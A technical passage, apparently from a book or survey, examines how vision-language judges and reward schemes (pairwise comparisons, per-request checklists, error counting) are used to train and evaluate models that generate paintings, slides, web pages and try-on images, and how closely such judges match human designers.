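Comparing rollouts with examples from outside the group restores some of the information that a win rate lacks. *Training AI to Paint with Code* (Narreddi, March 2026) describes a project that did this for watercolours. Narreddi, a designer, and Cameron Franz trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write JavaScript that paints pictures, such as one of a peach-coloured hibiscus.

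Their first reward added up nine signals. Five were VLM judgements of prompt fit, recognisability, aesthetics, technique and depth, which together made up 48% of the total. Code length counted for 32%, the preference scorer HPSv3 for 10%, and two checks on the code for 5% each. By the time the reward levelled off at around 0.65, every rollout was much the same flat, clip-art flower with five rounded petals.

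The five VLM verdicts correlated with each other at 0.85 to 0.95. At a correlation of 0.9, the average of five equally variable scores correlates at 0.96 with each of them, so four of the five judges added very little. The length signal had reached its maximum by step 30 and no longer distinguished between rollouts. HPSv3 still varied, but had a weight of only 0.10.

Narreddi then rated 1,664 generated images by hand and built a pool of 581 references, 117 of them from the top category. In the new reward, a judge compared each rollout with two references drawn at random, and the share of comparisons the rollout won made up 60% of the reward. HPSv3 made up 30%, and simple checks on the code and its length made up 5% each. The next run reached 0.65 three times faster and kept climbing, while the code shrank from 13,500 tokens to under 2,000.

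This result is promising for comparisons, but it doesn't isolate their effect. The form of the verdict, the number of signals, their weights and the treatment of length all changed at once, and the hand-rated references added a human standard that the first reward lacked. The two reward curves also measure different things. A score of 0.65 under the old formula doesn't measure how many references a picture would have beaten, so passing that mark in the second run doesn't show that its pictures were better.

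A fixed pool of references is most useful while the policy's work is roughly as good as the references. If the references are so good that every rollout loses both comparisons, all rollouts score 0 and the policy learns nothing from this part of the reward. The same happens when the policy has become so good that it always wins. The developer may therefore have to replace the pool as training goes on. A fixed pool also ties the policy to the taste of whoever rated the references, in this case a single designer.

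For tasks that improve an existing design, the starting point can serve as the standard. In Scene-Designer, the policy furnishes a room one change at a time, trying several alternative changes at each step. A frozen copy of the model ranks the resulting rooms, and Liu and colleagues add a second reward based on the copy's comparison of each new room with the room before the change. The ranking alone would always produce a winner, even if every change had made the room worse. After training, the share of blocked windows that took five or more moves to clear fell from 21% to 5%. Other parts of the reward also encouraged efficient work, so the drop can't be attributed to the comparison with the previous room alone.

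### A checklist for each design

*AesCode* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write slides, posters and dashboards as web code, and writes a new checklist for each request. (It is unrelated to the AesCoder models above.) An image generator first draws a reference picture from the request. The picture may contain garbled text or wrong figures, so the policy has to follow its layout and style without copying its content.

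GPT-5.5 then turns the request and the picture into a design graph, which lists the elements on the page, such as headings, charts and groups of cards, and the relations between them, such as "contains" or "aligned with". It uses the graph to write yes/no questions, 14 on average, each about a particular element or relation or about the page as a whole. For a laptop advertisement, one question is whether the headline is in the upper left, and another is whether there are more than three feature descriptions on the right. The correct answer to the second is no, so a judge that answered yes to everything would not give full marks. During training, GPT-5.5 answers the questions using only the rendered page, not the reference picture.

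The other rewards come from six automatic checks, which cover whether the page runs, whether the required text appears, whether anything spills over the edge, whether tables and charts contain the right data, and how closely the positions of text and empty space match the reference. Adding up such different measures can leave the checklist with little influence. Suppose four pages score 0, 1, 0 and 1 on an automatic check and 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 on the checklist. GRPO on the summed scores gives advantages of −1.09, 0.90, −0.90 and 1.09, which depend almost entirely on the automatic check.

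To avoid this, Gao and colleagues normalise each reward v separately and then average the results over the rewards that apply to the request:

Aᵢ = average over v of (sᵢᵥ − meanᵥ) / stdᵥ

Here sᵢᵥ is page i's score on reward v, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's scores on that reward. The four pages now get −1, 0, 0 and 1, so the two measures count equally.

In the team's tests, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way reached a visual score of 75.80 out of 100. Summing the same rewards before normalisation reduced the score to 70.68. Replacing the checklist with a single overall VLM score had a larger effect, reducing the result to 68.91, barely above the 68.12 that the policy reached with the automatic checks alone. A checklist that GPT-5.5 wrote straight from the request and the picture, without a design graph, gave 72.61.

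These figures probably favour the checklist somewhat, because the visual score is itself a checklist pass rate, although it uses different questions, about 36 per request, based on the request without the reference picture. The score matched people's choices between two pages 80.66% of the time, so it reflects human preferences fairly well. But the human study compared the larger AesCode model with GPT-5.5, not policies trained on different forms of reward.

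Normalising each reward separately also brings back the problem of small differences in each one. If three of four pages pass 13 of 14 questions and the fourth passes all 14, the fourth has an advantage of 1.73 on the checklist. A single wrong answer from the judge is enough to cause that. The questions also restrict the policy, because many of them describe the layout of one reference picture. An equally attractive page with its headline on the right would lose marks.

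### Counting errors

Some tasks have no reference answer from which to write a checklist. Ikezogwo and colleagues, at Amazon and the University of Washington, studied virtual try-on, in which a model combines a photograph of a person and a picture of a garment into an image of the person wearing it. The fabric can fall in many acceptable ways, but a wrong sleeve length or a broken pattern makes the image useless to a shopper. The researchers therefore tried two ways of rewarding the absence of errors.

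In explicit counting, the judge lists the errors in each of five areas, such as the fit of the garment, its colours and patterns, and the person's unchanged face and background. It marks every error as minor or major, and a fixed formula turns the list into a score for the area:

R_area = g(sum of the errors' weights)

where g falls as the sum rises. In implicit counting, the judge has instructions to count the errors internally and output only a score between 0 and 1 for each area, with a short summary that doesn't affect the reward. The reward is the average of the five scores, which the team rescales within each group to limit the effect of extreme values.

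They compared both methods with a single overall score and with a weighted checklist, which the judge wrote for each case without a reference answer. GPT-5-mini was the judge in all four training runs. The table gives the weighted number of errors that evaluators found in the results, so lower is better. One test used pictures of the garment lying flat, and the other used pictures of a person wearing it.

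| Reward in training | Flat garment, GPT-5 as evaluator | Worn garment, GPT-5 | Worn garment, Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.02 | 5.49 | 7.11 |
| Overall score | 5.37 | 5.28 | 5.55 |
| Checklist | 5.60 | 5.53 | 5.91 |
| Explicit error count | 6.03 | 5.72 | not tested |
| Implicit error count | 5.31 | 5.20 | 5.38 |

Explicit counting failed because the lists were unstable. The judge could find no errors in one image and 17 in a nearly identical one, since it might list a flaw once, split it into several or overlook it. Across one stage of training, it reported no errors in 24.5% of the images and as many as 26 in others. GRPO then treated these inconsistencies in the lists as differences in quality. Implicit counting is more stable but harder to inspect, because the developer sees only a score and a summary and cannot check whether the judge counted anything.

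Training with implicit counting leads to slightly fewer errors than training with a plain overall score, with a difference of 0.06 errors for flat garments and 0.08 for worn ones when GPT-5 is the judge. The gap is 0.17 when the judge is Qwen3.6, an open model from a different developer, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to OpenAI's judges. People ranked images in only 25 cases, all from the starting model. Those rankings support the error count as a measure, but they don't show that people prefer the images from the model trained with implicit counting.

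The checklist did worse than the overall score here, the opposite of what happened in AesCode. The choice of measure doesn't explain this, because even on a checklist-based measure, the policy trained with a checklist scored 0.826 for flat garments, against 0.875 for the one trained with implicit counting. The source of the questions is a more likely reason. AesCode's questions came from a concrete picture of one good solution and referred to particular elements of it. Without such a picture, according to Ikezogwo and colleagues, the questions became too general to catch the faults of a particular image. At one point in training, images failed only 3% of the questions, so the judge's answers did little to distinguish one image from another.

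## What counts as a correct aesthetic judgement

A VLM judge's accuracy is always a measure of its agreement with somebody's answers. In the work described so far, the answers came from users of an app, graduate students or, for the watercolours, a single designer. These people can want different things, so a judge that matches one group well may match another badly.

### Three possible targets

An aesthetic reward might track the taste of the person who made the request, the average taste of a population, or the judgement of trained designers. For a bakery's home page, all three may favour much the same design. They differ when a music venue asks for a deliberately harsh concert poster, with clashing colours, crooked type and a crowded layout. Suppose a model produces one such poster and one tidy poster, and the client prefers the harsh one, while 80 of 100 randomly chosen people prefer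 the tidy one.

When a client asks for a harsh poster, a reward that follows the client's taste makes such posters more likely, whereas a reward that follows average taste makes them less likely, even though the judge has predicted public taste correctly.

Designers' verdicts depend on what they are asked. They would probably mark the harsh poster down for colour harmony and up for matching the requested mood. In *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) asked professionals "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" rather than which design they liked more, because answers about liking might reflect personal taste instead of professional standards. A designer could choose to deliver the harsh poster and still dislike it.

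The true objective was defined earlier as the considered preference of the intended users, which is a population's taste. Here that population is the people who might come to the concert, not everyone who might rate the poster. By this standard, the client is right and the 80 are wrong if those people enjoy harsh posters, but the client is wrong if the poster puts them off.

A judge can follow the client or the intended audience only if it takes the brief into account. Models trained specifically to judge aesthetics often fail to do so. *AesCanvas* (2026) tested whether models could tell if an image suited its context. The correct answer was yes in 38% of the 291 yes/no cases. Four specialist models answered yes in 59% to 77% of cases, because they tended to accept good-looking images that didn't fit. The strongest closed general-purpose models erred the other way, answering yes in only 21%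 to 30%. With a specialist model as judge, a tidy poster could win even though the brief asked for a harsh one.

### How far people agree

Trained designers often disagree about which of two designs is better. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) showed 20 professional designers the same 600 pairs of app screens, generated by GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, and asked which screen in each pair was better. Two designers agreed on 62.4% of pairs on average, where coin tosses would give 50%. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) reports identical figures, so it probably uses the same data and isn't independent confirmation.

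Agreement varied with the type of screen. It was 72% for forms, but only 54% to 57% for login, camera and media-player screens. Peng and colleagues then asked for the reasons behind choices on 106 pairs that had split the designers almost evenly. Designers differed over whether they preferred sparse or dense screens and light or dark themes, and some valued decorative pictures that others found distracting.

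Averages over many votes can hide this kind of disagreement. In UI-Bench, ten AI tools each built a website or web app for 30 briefs, and invited professionals, about two thirds of them designers, cast 4,075 votes between pairs. They had to view each page in full before voting and didn't know which tool had made it. A rating system from online gaming turned the votes into a score for each tool. The top tool, Orchids, won 67.5% of its comparisons and the bottom one, Replit, won 38.9%, and the uncertainty ranges of their ratings didn't overlap. Some of Orchids' losses probably came from weaker pages and others from differences in taste, and the ratings can't separate the two. A benchmark can rank tools reliably without separating them, but a reward model has to rank individual pages.

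*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on two criteria separately. Two groups of five professional designers compared posters, flyers, logos and similar designs from four image generators. One group judged style, including mood, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typography. The other judged how accurately the designs followed a literal description. Each criterion had its own 80 briefs, and for each brief the designers chose between pairs of images to produce a ranking of the four.

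For two designers' rankings of four images, which form six pairs, Kendall's τ is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

τ is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. The probability that the designers agree on a given pair is (1 + τ) / 2. Across the nine criteria, the average τ ranged from 0.10 for colour harmony (55% agreement) to 0.22 for typography (61%). Zhu and colleagues computed the same measure for other data and found 0.14 for rankings of sushi, 0.22 for films and 0.30 for photo-style generated images.

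The τ of 0.22 for typography applies to only one of TASTE's two typography criteria, which covers whether the required text is present, correctly spelt and as the brief directed. The other covers craft, such as the choice of font, spacing and alignment, and its τ is only 0.12. Designers therefore agree more about whether the text is correct than about whether it looks good. With 80 briefs per criterion, the difference between 0.12 and colour harmony's 0.10 could easily be chance.

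Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AUV-Bench*, found something similar for web pages. They collected three ratings from professional designers for each of 1,395 pages on eight criteria. They excluded seven designers who had given every page the same extreme score, which left 44. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.33 for colour and typography to 0.43 for layout.

People may disagree because their judgements vary at random or because they have settled but opposite tastes. Zhu and colleagues argue against opposing camps because majority votes seldom ran in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Such circles appeared for 6% to 15% of briefs, compared with 21% under random voting. This doesn't rule out two opposing camps, because they wouldn't produce circles either. If three designers share one ranking and two share the reverse, the majority always follows the three.

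DesignPref offers some evidence that part of the disagreement between designers is stable personal taste. Peng and colleagues trained small scoring models on the designers' choices and tested them on new pairs. Models trained on 360 choices by one designer predicted that designer's other choices 60.2% of the time on average. A single model trained on all the designers' choices, 20 times as many, was only slightly less accurate, at 57.5%.

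### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Disagreement limits how well a judge can do, but the limit depends on the target. Suppose a share p of designers prefers the first of two pages. Two designers chosen at random agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If a fraction p of designers prefers one screen to another, a judge that gives everyone the same verdict can match at most the larger of p and 1 − p. When p is 0.75, two designers agree 62.5% of the time, and the best such judge matches a designer 75% of the time. The 62.4% agreement between designers in DesignPref therefore implies a limit of about 75% for similar designers and screens, or less if some pairs of screens divide designers more than others.

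This limit doesn't apply to a judge that predicts a particular client's taste, because it can give different clients different verdicts. The client's own consistency limits it instead. Peng and colleagues did not repeat questions to measure this, but they noticed that designers sometimes changed their answer while deciding.

Experts' aesthetic judgements also depend on whether they score images or rank them directly. In *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark*, eight experts did both. The rankings implied by their scores were a poor match for their own direct rankings, and the experts agreed with one another more about the best and worst images when they ranked directly. Some apparent disagreement about taste may therefore come from scoring.

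A judge that predicts the majority could in principle be right every time, although the majority on a small panel depends partly on who is on it. Zhu and colleagues put the ceiling for matching their panels at 74.1%, the average share of the five votes that went to the more popular image. They treat this as the accuracy of a single designer, but it counts each designer's own vote towards the majority. Five people voting at random would average 69% by the same measure.

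A fairer figure compares each designer with the other four. The panels split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. In a 5–0 split, everyone agrees with the rest, and in a 4–1 split, four of the five do. In a 3–2 split, the two in the minority disagree with most of the others, while the three in the majority face a 2–2 tie. Counting a tie as half right gives

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 ≈ 0.60

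One designer predicts the others' choices about 60% of the time. A judge could exceed that benchmark by learning what designers have in common. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model on their data that matched the majority on 61.1% of pairs, which is about as accurate as a designer but well below 74.1%.

For ratings, the limit is a correlation. In AUV-Bench, the average of three designers' ratings had a reliability of 0.64, which is roughly the correlation to expect between their averages and those of another three designers. Even a judge that exactly matched the views of designers as a group could reach a correlation of only about 0.80 (the square root of 0.64) with the three designers' averages, because chance differences between designers affect those averages.

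### How well VLMs predict each criterion

*MLLM as a UI Judge* (Luera, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs' judgements with the average ratings of online workers. The workers rated interfaces from 1 to 7 on nine qualities, and the researchers kept 9,296 responses on 24 professionally made designs. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.2-11B then compared the designs in pairs. A judgement counted as correct if it favoured the design with the higher average rating, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

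Claude did best overall, with 60.0%. It correctly picked the more interesting design 78.5% of the time and the more visually pleasing one 68.5% of the time. On ease of use and comfort it scored 47.0% and 47.8%, no better than guessing. GPT-4o had a similar pattern, and Llama stayed close to chance throughout. With only 24 designs, small differences between criteria mean little, but the gap between interest and ease of use is large. These models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date for current models.

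Accuracy also depended on how far apart the two designs' human ratings were. When the ratings were similar, all three models were only slightly better than chance, but GPT-4o and Claude reached about 90% on the pairs that differed most. About three quarters of the models' absolute scores fell within one point of the human scores. However, the average human rating for every quality was close to 6, so a judge that always answered 6 would also often have been close.

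In TASTE, the target was the majority judgement of five designers. Zhu and colleagues tested six open-weight VLMs with up to about 33 billion parameters and three scorers that rate one image at a time. The table compares the largest VLM and the best scorer with the agreement between two designers, which is calculated from τ. Guessing gives 50% in every column.

| Criterion | Two designers agree | Qwen3-VL-32B matches majority | HPSv2.1 matches majority |
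|---|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy | 61% | 54.0% | 53.1% |
| Spatial accuracy | 59% | 52.8% | 52.3% |
| Overall preference, literal brief | 58% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Overall preference, stylistic brief | 58% | 59.3% | 56.1% |
| Mood and tone | 57% | 55.7% | 59.0% |
| Colour accuracy | 57% | 52.7% | 54.2% |
| Visual hierarchy | 56% | 48.2% | 48.7% |
| Typographic craft | 56% | 51.8% | 50.4% |
| Colour harmony | 55% | 53.1% | 57.1% |

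Each model percentage comes from 480 pairs, so anything between about 45% and 55% is compatible with guessing. Qwen3-VL-32B was clearly better than chance only on stylistic preference. Both models fell 7 to 8 points short of the designers' agreement on text accuracy, and the gap was about as large for visual hierarchy. The designers agreed most on text accuracy, and differences in taste are the least plausible explanation for a gap there.

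Part of the problem was that the VLMs' verdicts often depended on the images' positions. Zhu and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as half right. Depending on the VLM, 44% to 87% of verdicts favoured the same position after the images were swapped, and therefore a different image. When a VLM chose the same image in both orders, it matched the majority 55% to 66% of the time.

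Larger models do better. AUV-Bench, from September 2026, tested how well seven frontier models predict the designers' average ratings of web pages. Averaged over the eight criteria, the models' rank correlations with the designers ranged from 0.50 to 0.57 (guessing would give 0). Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.7-Plus scored highest, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The reliability figures imply that a single designer's ratings would correlate with the average of three others at about 0.48. By this measure, the frontier models predict a panel's ratings slightly better than one designer would, but remain well below the limit of 0.80.

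That result doesn't show that they are good judges for GRPO, which compares rollouts for the same request, because pages for 1,395 different sites vary far more than those rollouts do. To test finer distinctions, Deng and colleagues damaged pages in controlled ways, for example by disrupting the spacing or typography, and had two of the models rate the damaged versions. The overall score stayed the same for 83.5% of pages with Qwen3.7-Plus and 86.4% with Qwen3.8-Max. Two rollouts that differed only by such a fault would usually get the same reward.

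The models did better when shown both versions together. Claude Opus 5 identified the damaged one 91.1% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 87.6%, against 50% for guessing. Qwen3.7-Plus was right only 60.8% of the time, although it had the joint-highest correlation with the designers' ratings. The models were much worse at explaining the damage. Even the best, Claude Opus 5, picked the right version, named exactly the affected criteria and located every fault in only 24.7% of cases.

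### Whether there is anything to get wrong

These tests assume that a judge can be mistaken about looks. Peng and colleagues open their paper with a line from David Hume that suggests otherwise: "Beauty is no quality in things themselves". On this view, whether a poster is beautiful depends on the viewer's response, viewers respond differently, and no response is the correct one, so a judge has no fact to get wrong. A VLM's verdict would be one more response among many, and it could not be inaccurate as a reward. Training on it would produce posters that suit a different taste but are no worse.

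The line comes from *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), where Hume describes this view and then argues that the joint verdict of practised, unprejudiced critics can serve as a standard. This is a reason to use trained designers' judgements as the target, but only if the designers agree, and in these studies they often don't.

A more modest reply is that a judge can be right or wrong about people's preferences even if there is no truth about beauty. There is a fact about whether the client would choose the harsh poster after considering both, and a judge that predicts the wrong choice has made an error.

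This reply requires preferences to be consistent enough to predict. The evidence for groups is good, since the designers in TASTE agreed more than random voters would on all nine criteria. The evidence for individuals is weaker, since the personal models in DesignPref predicted choices only modestly better than chance. None of the designers in TASTE made circular choices among the four images for a brief, but they compared images one pair after another until the ranking was settled, which may have encouraged consistency.

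A second reason to call a verdict wrong is that it overlooks a defect that people with opposite tastes can both object to, such as a misspelt headline. The designers in TASTE agreed closely on text accuracy, which supports this, but they agreed much less when they rated images as having no, minor or major departures from the request. Krippendorff's alpha for those ratings was only 0.14 in one group and 0.17 in the other, slightly below the figure for their rankings. One designer found major faults in 3% of images and another in 26%. Much of the disagreement was between "none" and "minor", so they may agree more about serious faults.

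Whether something is a defect can also depend on the purpose. The guidelines behind AUV-Bench recommend limiting accent colours to about a tenth of the page and using no more than one Latin typeface. The harsh poster deliberately breaks both rules, and the client would complain if it followed them. The guidelines also set a minimum contrast between text and background. If low contrast makes the date and venue unreadable, that is a defect for this client as well as for everyone else.

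The sceptical argument still has some force where a group is evenly divided. If half the designers prefer a dark page and half a light one, neither verdict is wrong about the group, though either can be wrong about the client. If 55% of clients prefer light pages and 45% prefer dark ones, a judge that always favours light pages is right about the majority. But training on its verdicts would push every page towards a light theme that 45% of clients don't want, and many such choices together could make designs converge on one look. A judge that follows each client's stated preference avoids this, but a test against majority votes would count its verdicts for clients who prefer dark pages as errors. A developer therefore has to decide whether the judge should match the majority's preference or each client's before testing it.

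## What a judge can tell about function from a rendering

Function is hard to judge from a picture of a web page because it depends on what happens when somebody uses the page. It should otherwise be easier to judge than looks, since people can disagree about whether a shop's website is attractive but rarely disagree about whether its order button places an order.

### Working and looking as if it works

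Functional quality is how well something serves its purpose when its intended users use it. Functional appearance is how much it looks like it would work.

Suppose a model writes two versions of a shop page, one with a working order button and one whose button has no code attached. The two screenshots can be identical, so a judge that sees only screenshots has no basis for preferring the working page, however capable it is. At best, it can learn how often pages that look like this one work. To tell the two versions apart, the judge needs either the code or a screenshot taken after the button is clicked.

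A picture of a chair contains more of the evidence, but the judge has to reason from it. A chair tips backwards when the combined centre of mass of chair and sitter moves behind the rear feet. Take a 5 kg chair whose own centre of mass is 20 cm in front of them. Empty, it stands firmly and looks sound. If a 70 kg sitter leans back until their centre of mass is 3 cm behind the rear feet, the combined position is

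(5 × 20 − 70 × 3) / 75 ≈ −1.5 cm

which is behind the feet, so the chair falls. To predict this, a judge would have to estimate distances from the picture and imagine a person who isn't in it.

An overhead view may show that a wardrobe blocks the door, but a diagonal view can hide the door behind the wardrobe. If the door opens inwards, a wardrobe half a metre away also blocks it, but the judge will detect this only if it checks the door's swing. Good grades for a room are therefore weak evidence that people can use it. In ScenePilot, for example, GPT-5.4's grades rose while more objects lacked proper support.

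### How often judges pick the better page

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, a different team from ReLook's) tested judges on web pages that people had used. The pages came from WebDev Arena, a site where users request a web page and vote between two models' versions. The team kept clear requests that called for several interactions and removed pages that failed to load. They replaced the users' votes with labels from two annotators with software backgrounds, who used both pages and chose the better one or declared a tie. The annotators' guidelines put working features ahead of looks unless the request was mainly about design.

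In a trial on 100 pairs without a shared checklist, two annotators agreed only 65.0% of the time. Gemini-2.5-Pro then wrote a checklist for each request, averaging about 30 yes/no items, and agreement on a sample of the final labels was 89.7%. The checklists made the labels more consistent, partly by fixing the criteria in advance.

The first page won 269 of the 654 pairs, the second won 276, and 109 were ties. Always choosing the second page would be right 42.2% of the time. The judges received the request, the code and, if they could take images, a screenshot of each page as it first loaded. They rated the pages from 1 to 5 on 13 criteria covering function, interface, code quality and interactivity, and the totals decided the winner. The table shows how often four of the 17 models matched the labels.

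| Judge | Pages scored singly | Pages compared in pairs | Pairs, true ties excluded | True ties recognised in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9% | 70.3% | 83.5% | 5 of 109 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.2% | 70.2% | 82.2% | 11 of 109 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 50.0% | 66.4% | 76.3% | 18 of 109 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50.3% | 65.8% | 76.7% | 12 of 109 |
| People | – | 84.6% | – | – |

GPT-4.1 did best of the models, scoring 14 points below people. The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows that ties caused more than half of GPT-4.1's errors. It missed 104 of the 109 ties and picked the wrong page, or wrongly declared a tie, in 90 of the other 545 pairs. For a reward, missing a tie is the less harmful mistake because neither page was better, but GRPO still turns the false difference into an advantage.

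Qwen2.5-VL-72B supplied ReLook's reward by scoring one page at a time. In WebDevJudge, it reached 50.0% when scoring this way, less than 8 points above always choosing the second page. Much of the problem seems to come from the rating scale. On pairs with a clear winner, Qwen's single-page ratings identified the winner 53.4% of the time, while its yes/no answers to the request's checklist did so 73.4% of the time. Part of that gain may come from checklist totals producing fewer false ties.

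Li and colleagues also varied what the judges saw. With only the opening screenshots, five VLMs matched the labels in 59.5% to 62.1% of pairs. With only the code, they matched 64.5% to 69.6%, and adding the screenshots to the code raised this by at most 2.6 points. An opening screenshot contains some evidence about which page is better, but these judges found most of it in the code too. When they scored pages one at a time, adding a screenshot could lower agreement with the labels. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 61.8% with the code alone to 59.2% with both.

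### Equivalence, feasibility and clicking

One cause of error was a failure to recognise functional equivalence, where two different features do the same job. A checklist for one page specified a star rating labelled "Demonstration", but the page labelled it "Presentation". Evaluators had instructions to accept a feature that served the same purpose under another name. A person accepted it, but a language model and an agent that operated the page both rejected it. A reward with this fault would penalise working features for their wording and push the policy towards copying the checklist's wording.

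The other cause was poor judgement of feasibility, meaning whether a user can carry out a task on the page. To measure this, Li and colleagues wrote 502 tasks for newly generated pages and tried each one by hand. They completed 279 and could not complete the other 223. The most common obstacle, in 35.9% of the failures, was an element that was on the page but did nothing, like the dead button. In another 30.9%, the element was missing.

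Two language models then judged the tasks from the code alone, and UI-TARS-1.5, an agent that works from screenshots, tried to carry them out. The rates below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Evaluator | Evidence | Possible tasks accepted | Impossible tasks accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Code | 90% | 43% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Code | 94% | 51% | 73.7% |
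| UI-TARS-1.5 | Clicking | 70% | 19% | 75.1% |

GPT-4.1 and the agent were equally accurate but made opposite mistakes. Code that seems to implement a feature can still fail when it runs, so the models that read the code accepted about half of the impossible tasks. The agent accepted far fewer, but it rejected 30% of the possible tasks, usually because it had failed to operate the page. In one case it couldn't find a "regenerate" button that was visible in its own screenshot, and concluded that the task was impossible.

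The same weakness explains why clicking did not help on the 654 pairs. The agent worked through each page's checklist, and a final step added up the results. This matched the labels 60.6% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 reached 65.0% and 66.3% with the same kind of checklist and no clicking. Some checklist items were too vague to separate the pages, and others were so specific that a small difference in design counted as a failure. The agent also made mistakes of its own, and the chance of a mistake grows with each step. If a check needs a sensible test, a successful click and a correct reading of the result, and each step independently succeeds 90% of the time, the whole check succeeds only 73% of the time.

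Combining the two kinds of evidence raised agreement by little more than a percentage point, to 66.2% for GPT-4.1 and 67.6% for DeepSeek-V3. The combination passed an interactive feature if either the agent or the language model accepted it. This rule can pass working features that the agent failed to operate, but it also passes broken buttons that the language model accepted. Rejecting those buttons would require a rule that passes a feature only if both accept it.

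### Why another benchmark reports 91%

*ArtifactsBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini-2.5-Pro, used as a judge, agreed with human experts 90.95% of the time on much the same kind of page, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached 71.3%. Gemini-2.5-Pro reached only 65.8% in WebDevJudge. ReLook used Qwen2.5-VL-72B to supply the reward and Gemini-2.5-Pro to grade the results, so the 91% figure applies only to its grader.

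The ArtifactsBench study used 280 requests with six models' answers to each. Several front-end engineers scored the answers without seeing the judge's scores, and the median became the human score. Six answers form 15 pairs, and the agreement rate is

(pairs that the judge and the engineers put in the same order) / (all pairs)

Ties account for part of the gap. WebDevJudge includes ties among the correct answers and marks the judge wrong for missing them, whereas ArtifactsBench defines agreement as choosing the same better answer. Leaving out WebDevJudge's ties raises Gemini's score from 65.8% to 76.7%, closing 11 points of the 25-point gap.

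The choice of pairs could explain much of the rest. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of pairs with an obvious winner and 65% of close ones. It would score 90.5% if 85% of the pairs had an obvious winner, but 71% if only 20% did. WebDevJudge removed pages that failed to load, which are the easiest to mark down. If the six models in ArtifactsBench differed widely in ability, many of its pairs would have had an obvious winner.

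The judges also worked with different material. In ArtifactsBench, Gemini had a ten-item checklist written for the request and three screenshots, taken before, during and after a scripted interaction. With only one screenshot, its agreement fell to 87.1%. In WebDevJudge's main test, Gemini had general criteria and a single opening screenshot. The benchmarks use different pages and labels, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the remaining 14 points each difference explains.

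*ArtifactsBench* also reports 94.4% consistency with WebDev Arena, but this figure measures how closely two rankings of whole models agree, based on how many places each model moves between them. Averaging over many tasks can make such a ranking reliable even if single verdicts are not. Suppose model A's page is better than model B's in 60% of tasks, and the judge is right 70% of the time. The judge will then prefer A's page in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of tasks. Over the benchmark's 1,825 tasks, it would almost certainly rank A above B.

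The choice of statistic matters even when the verdicts stay the same. *Omni2Web* (2026), a benchmark for building websites from audio and video, compared an automatic judge with blind human ratings of whether requested edits had succeeded. The two gave the same verdict on 76.5% of items. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

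Chance-corrected agreement here was 0.46, because chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement. The correlation between total scores for each output was 0.84, but the judge's scores averaged almost 11 points below the human ones, a difference that correlation doesn't measure. The correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 that *WebCompass* (2026) reports between Claude Opus 4.5 and people therefore can't be compared with WebDevJudge's 70%.

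The human benchmark needs the same care. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of judges of software engineering work, found that GPT-4 seemed to exceed the agreement between human annotators on some questions about commit messages. The lead was no longer statistically significant against a matched human baseline.

### Judges of 2026

WebDevJudge's published results cover models from 2025 and earlier. Newer benchmarks report higher agreement, but they use different pages and labels, so they don't show how much current models would narrow the 14-point gap between models and people on WebDevJudge.

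*JoyFrontBench* (November 2026) compared an automated judge with human labels on 726 pass/fail criteria for 30 web projects. Two people labelled each item independently and a third settled their disagreements. The judge matched 83.5% of the final labels. It also matched 13 of 15 comparisons that allowed ties (86.7%), but with so few comparisons the true rate could plausibly be from about 62% to 96%.

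Which model is the judge can matter more than how new it is. In *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), people and models assessed, step by step, whether complete web applications worked. People agreed with one another on 88.6% to 93.6% of steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to the human verdicts, slightly ahead of the newer Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.2 agreed with the other models on only 33% to 39% of steps. Random guessing on pass/fail steps would produce agreement about half the time, so GPT-5.2 was probably applying a different standard or failing to operate the applications.

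Agents that operate a page have also become more thorough. The judge in *WebCoder* (2026) restarts the application for each assessment and tests it before grading. In one task it filled a list to its limit of six, confirmed that the page blocked a seventh entry, and noted that the page showed no explanation. It did this in three sessions and gave the same grade each time. Such repeatability reduces the noise in a reward, but it does not rule out errors that the judge makes consistently.

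### What code and video add

*WebVR* (Dai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses video instead of screenshots. Models receive a recording of a web page and write code to recreate it. Software then records the recreated page while scrolling and hovering over its elements. For 50 cases, five design experts chose which of two recreations was closer to the original. Three VLMs judged the same pairs from the code, the video or both, with and without a checklist of yes/no questions about visible details.

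| Evidence | Average, no checklist | Average, checklist | Kimi-K2.5, no checklist | Kimi-K2.5, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 59.3% | 76.7% | 60% | 78% |
| Video | 66.7% | 79.3% | 72% | 86% |
| Code and video | 64.0% | 86.7% | 76% | 96% |

The checklist helped with every kind of evidence. Adding code to the video lowered the accuracy of both other judges, Gemini-3.0-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, when they had no checklist, but raised it when they had one. A likely reason is that the judges knew from the checklist's questions what to look for in the code.

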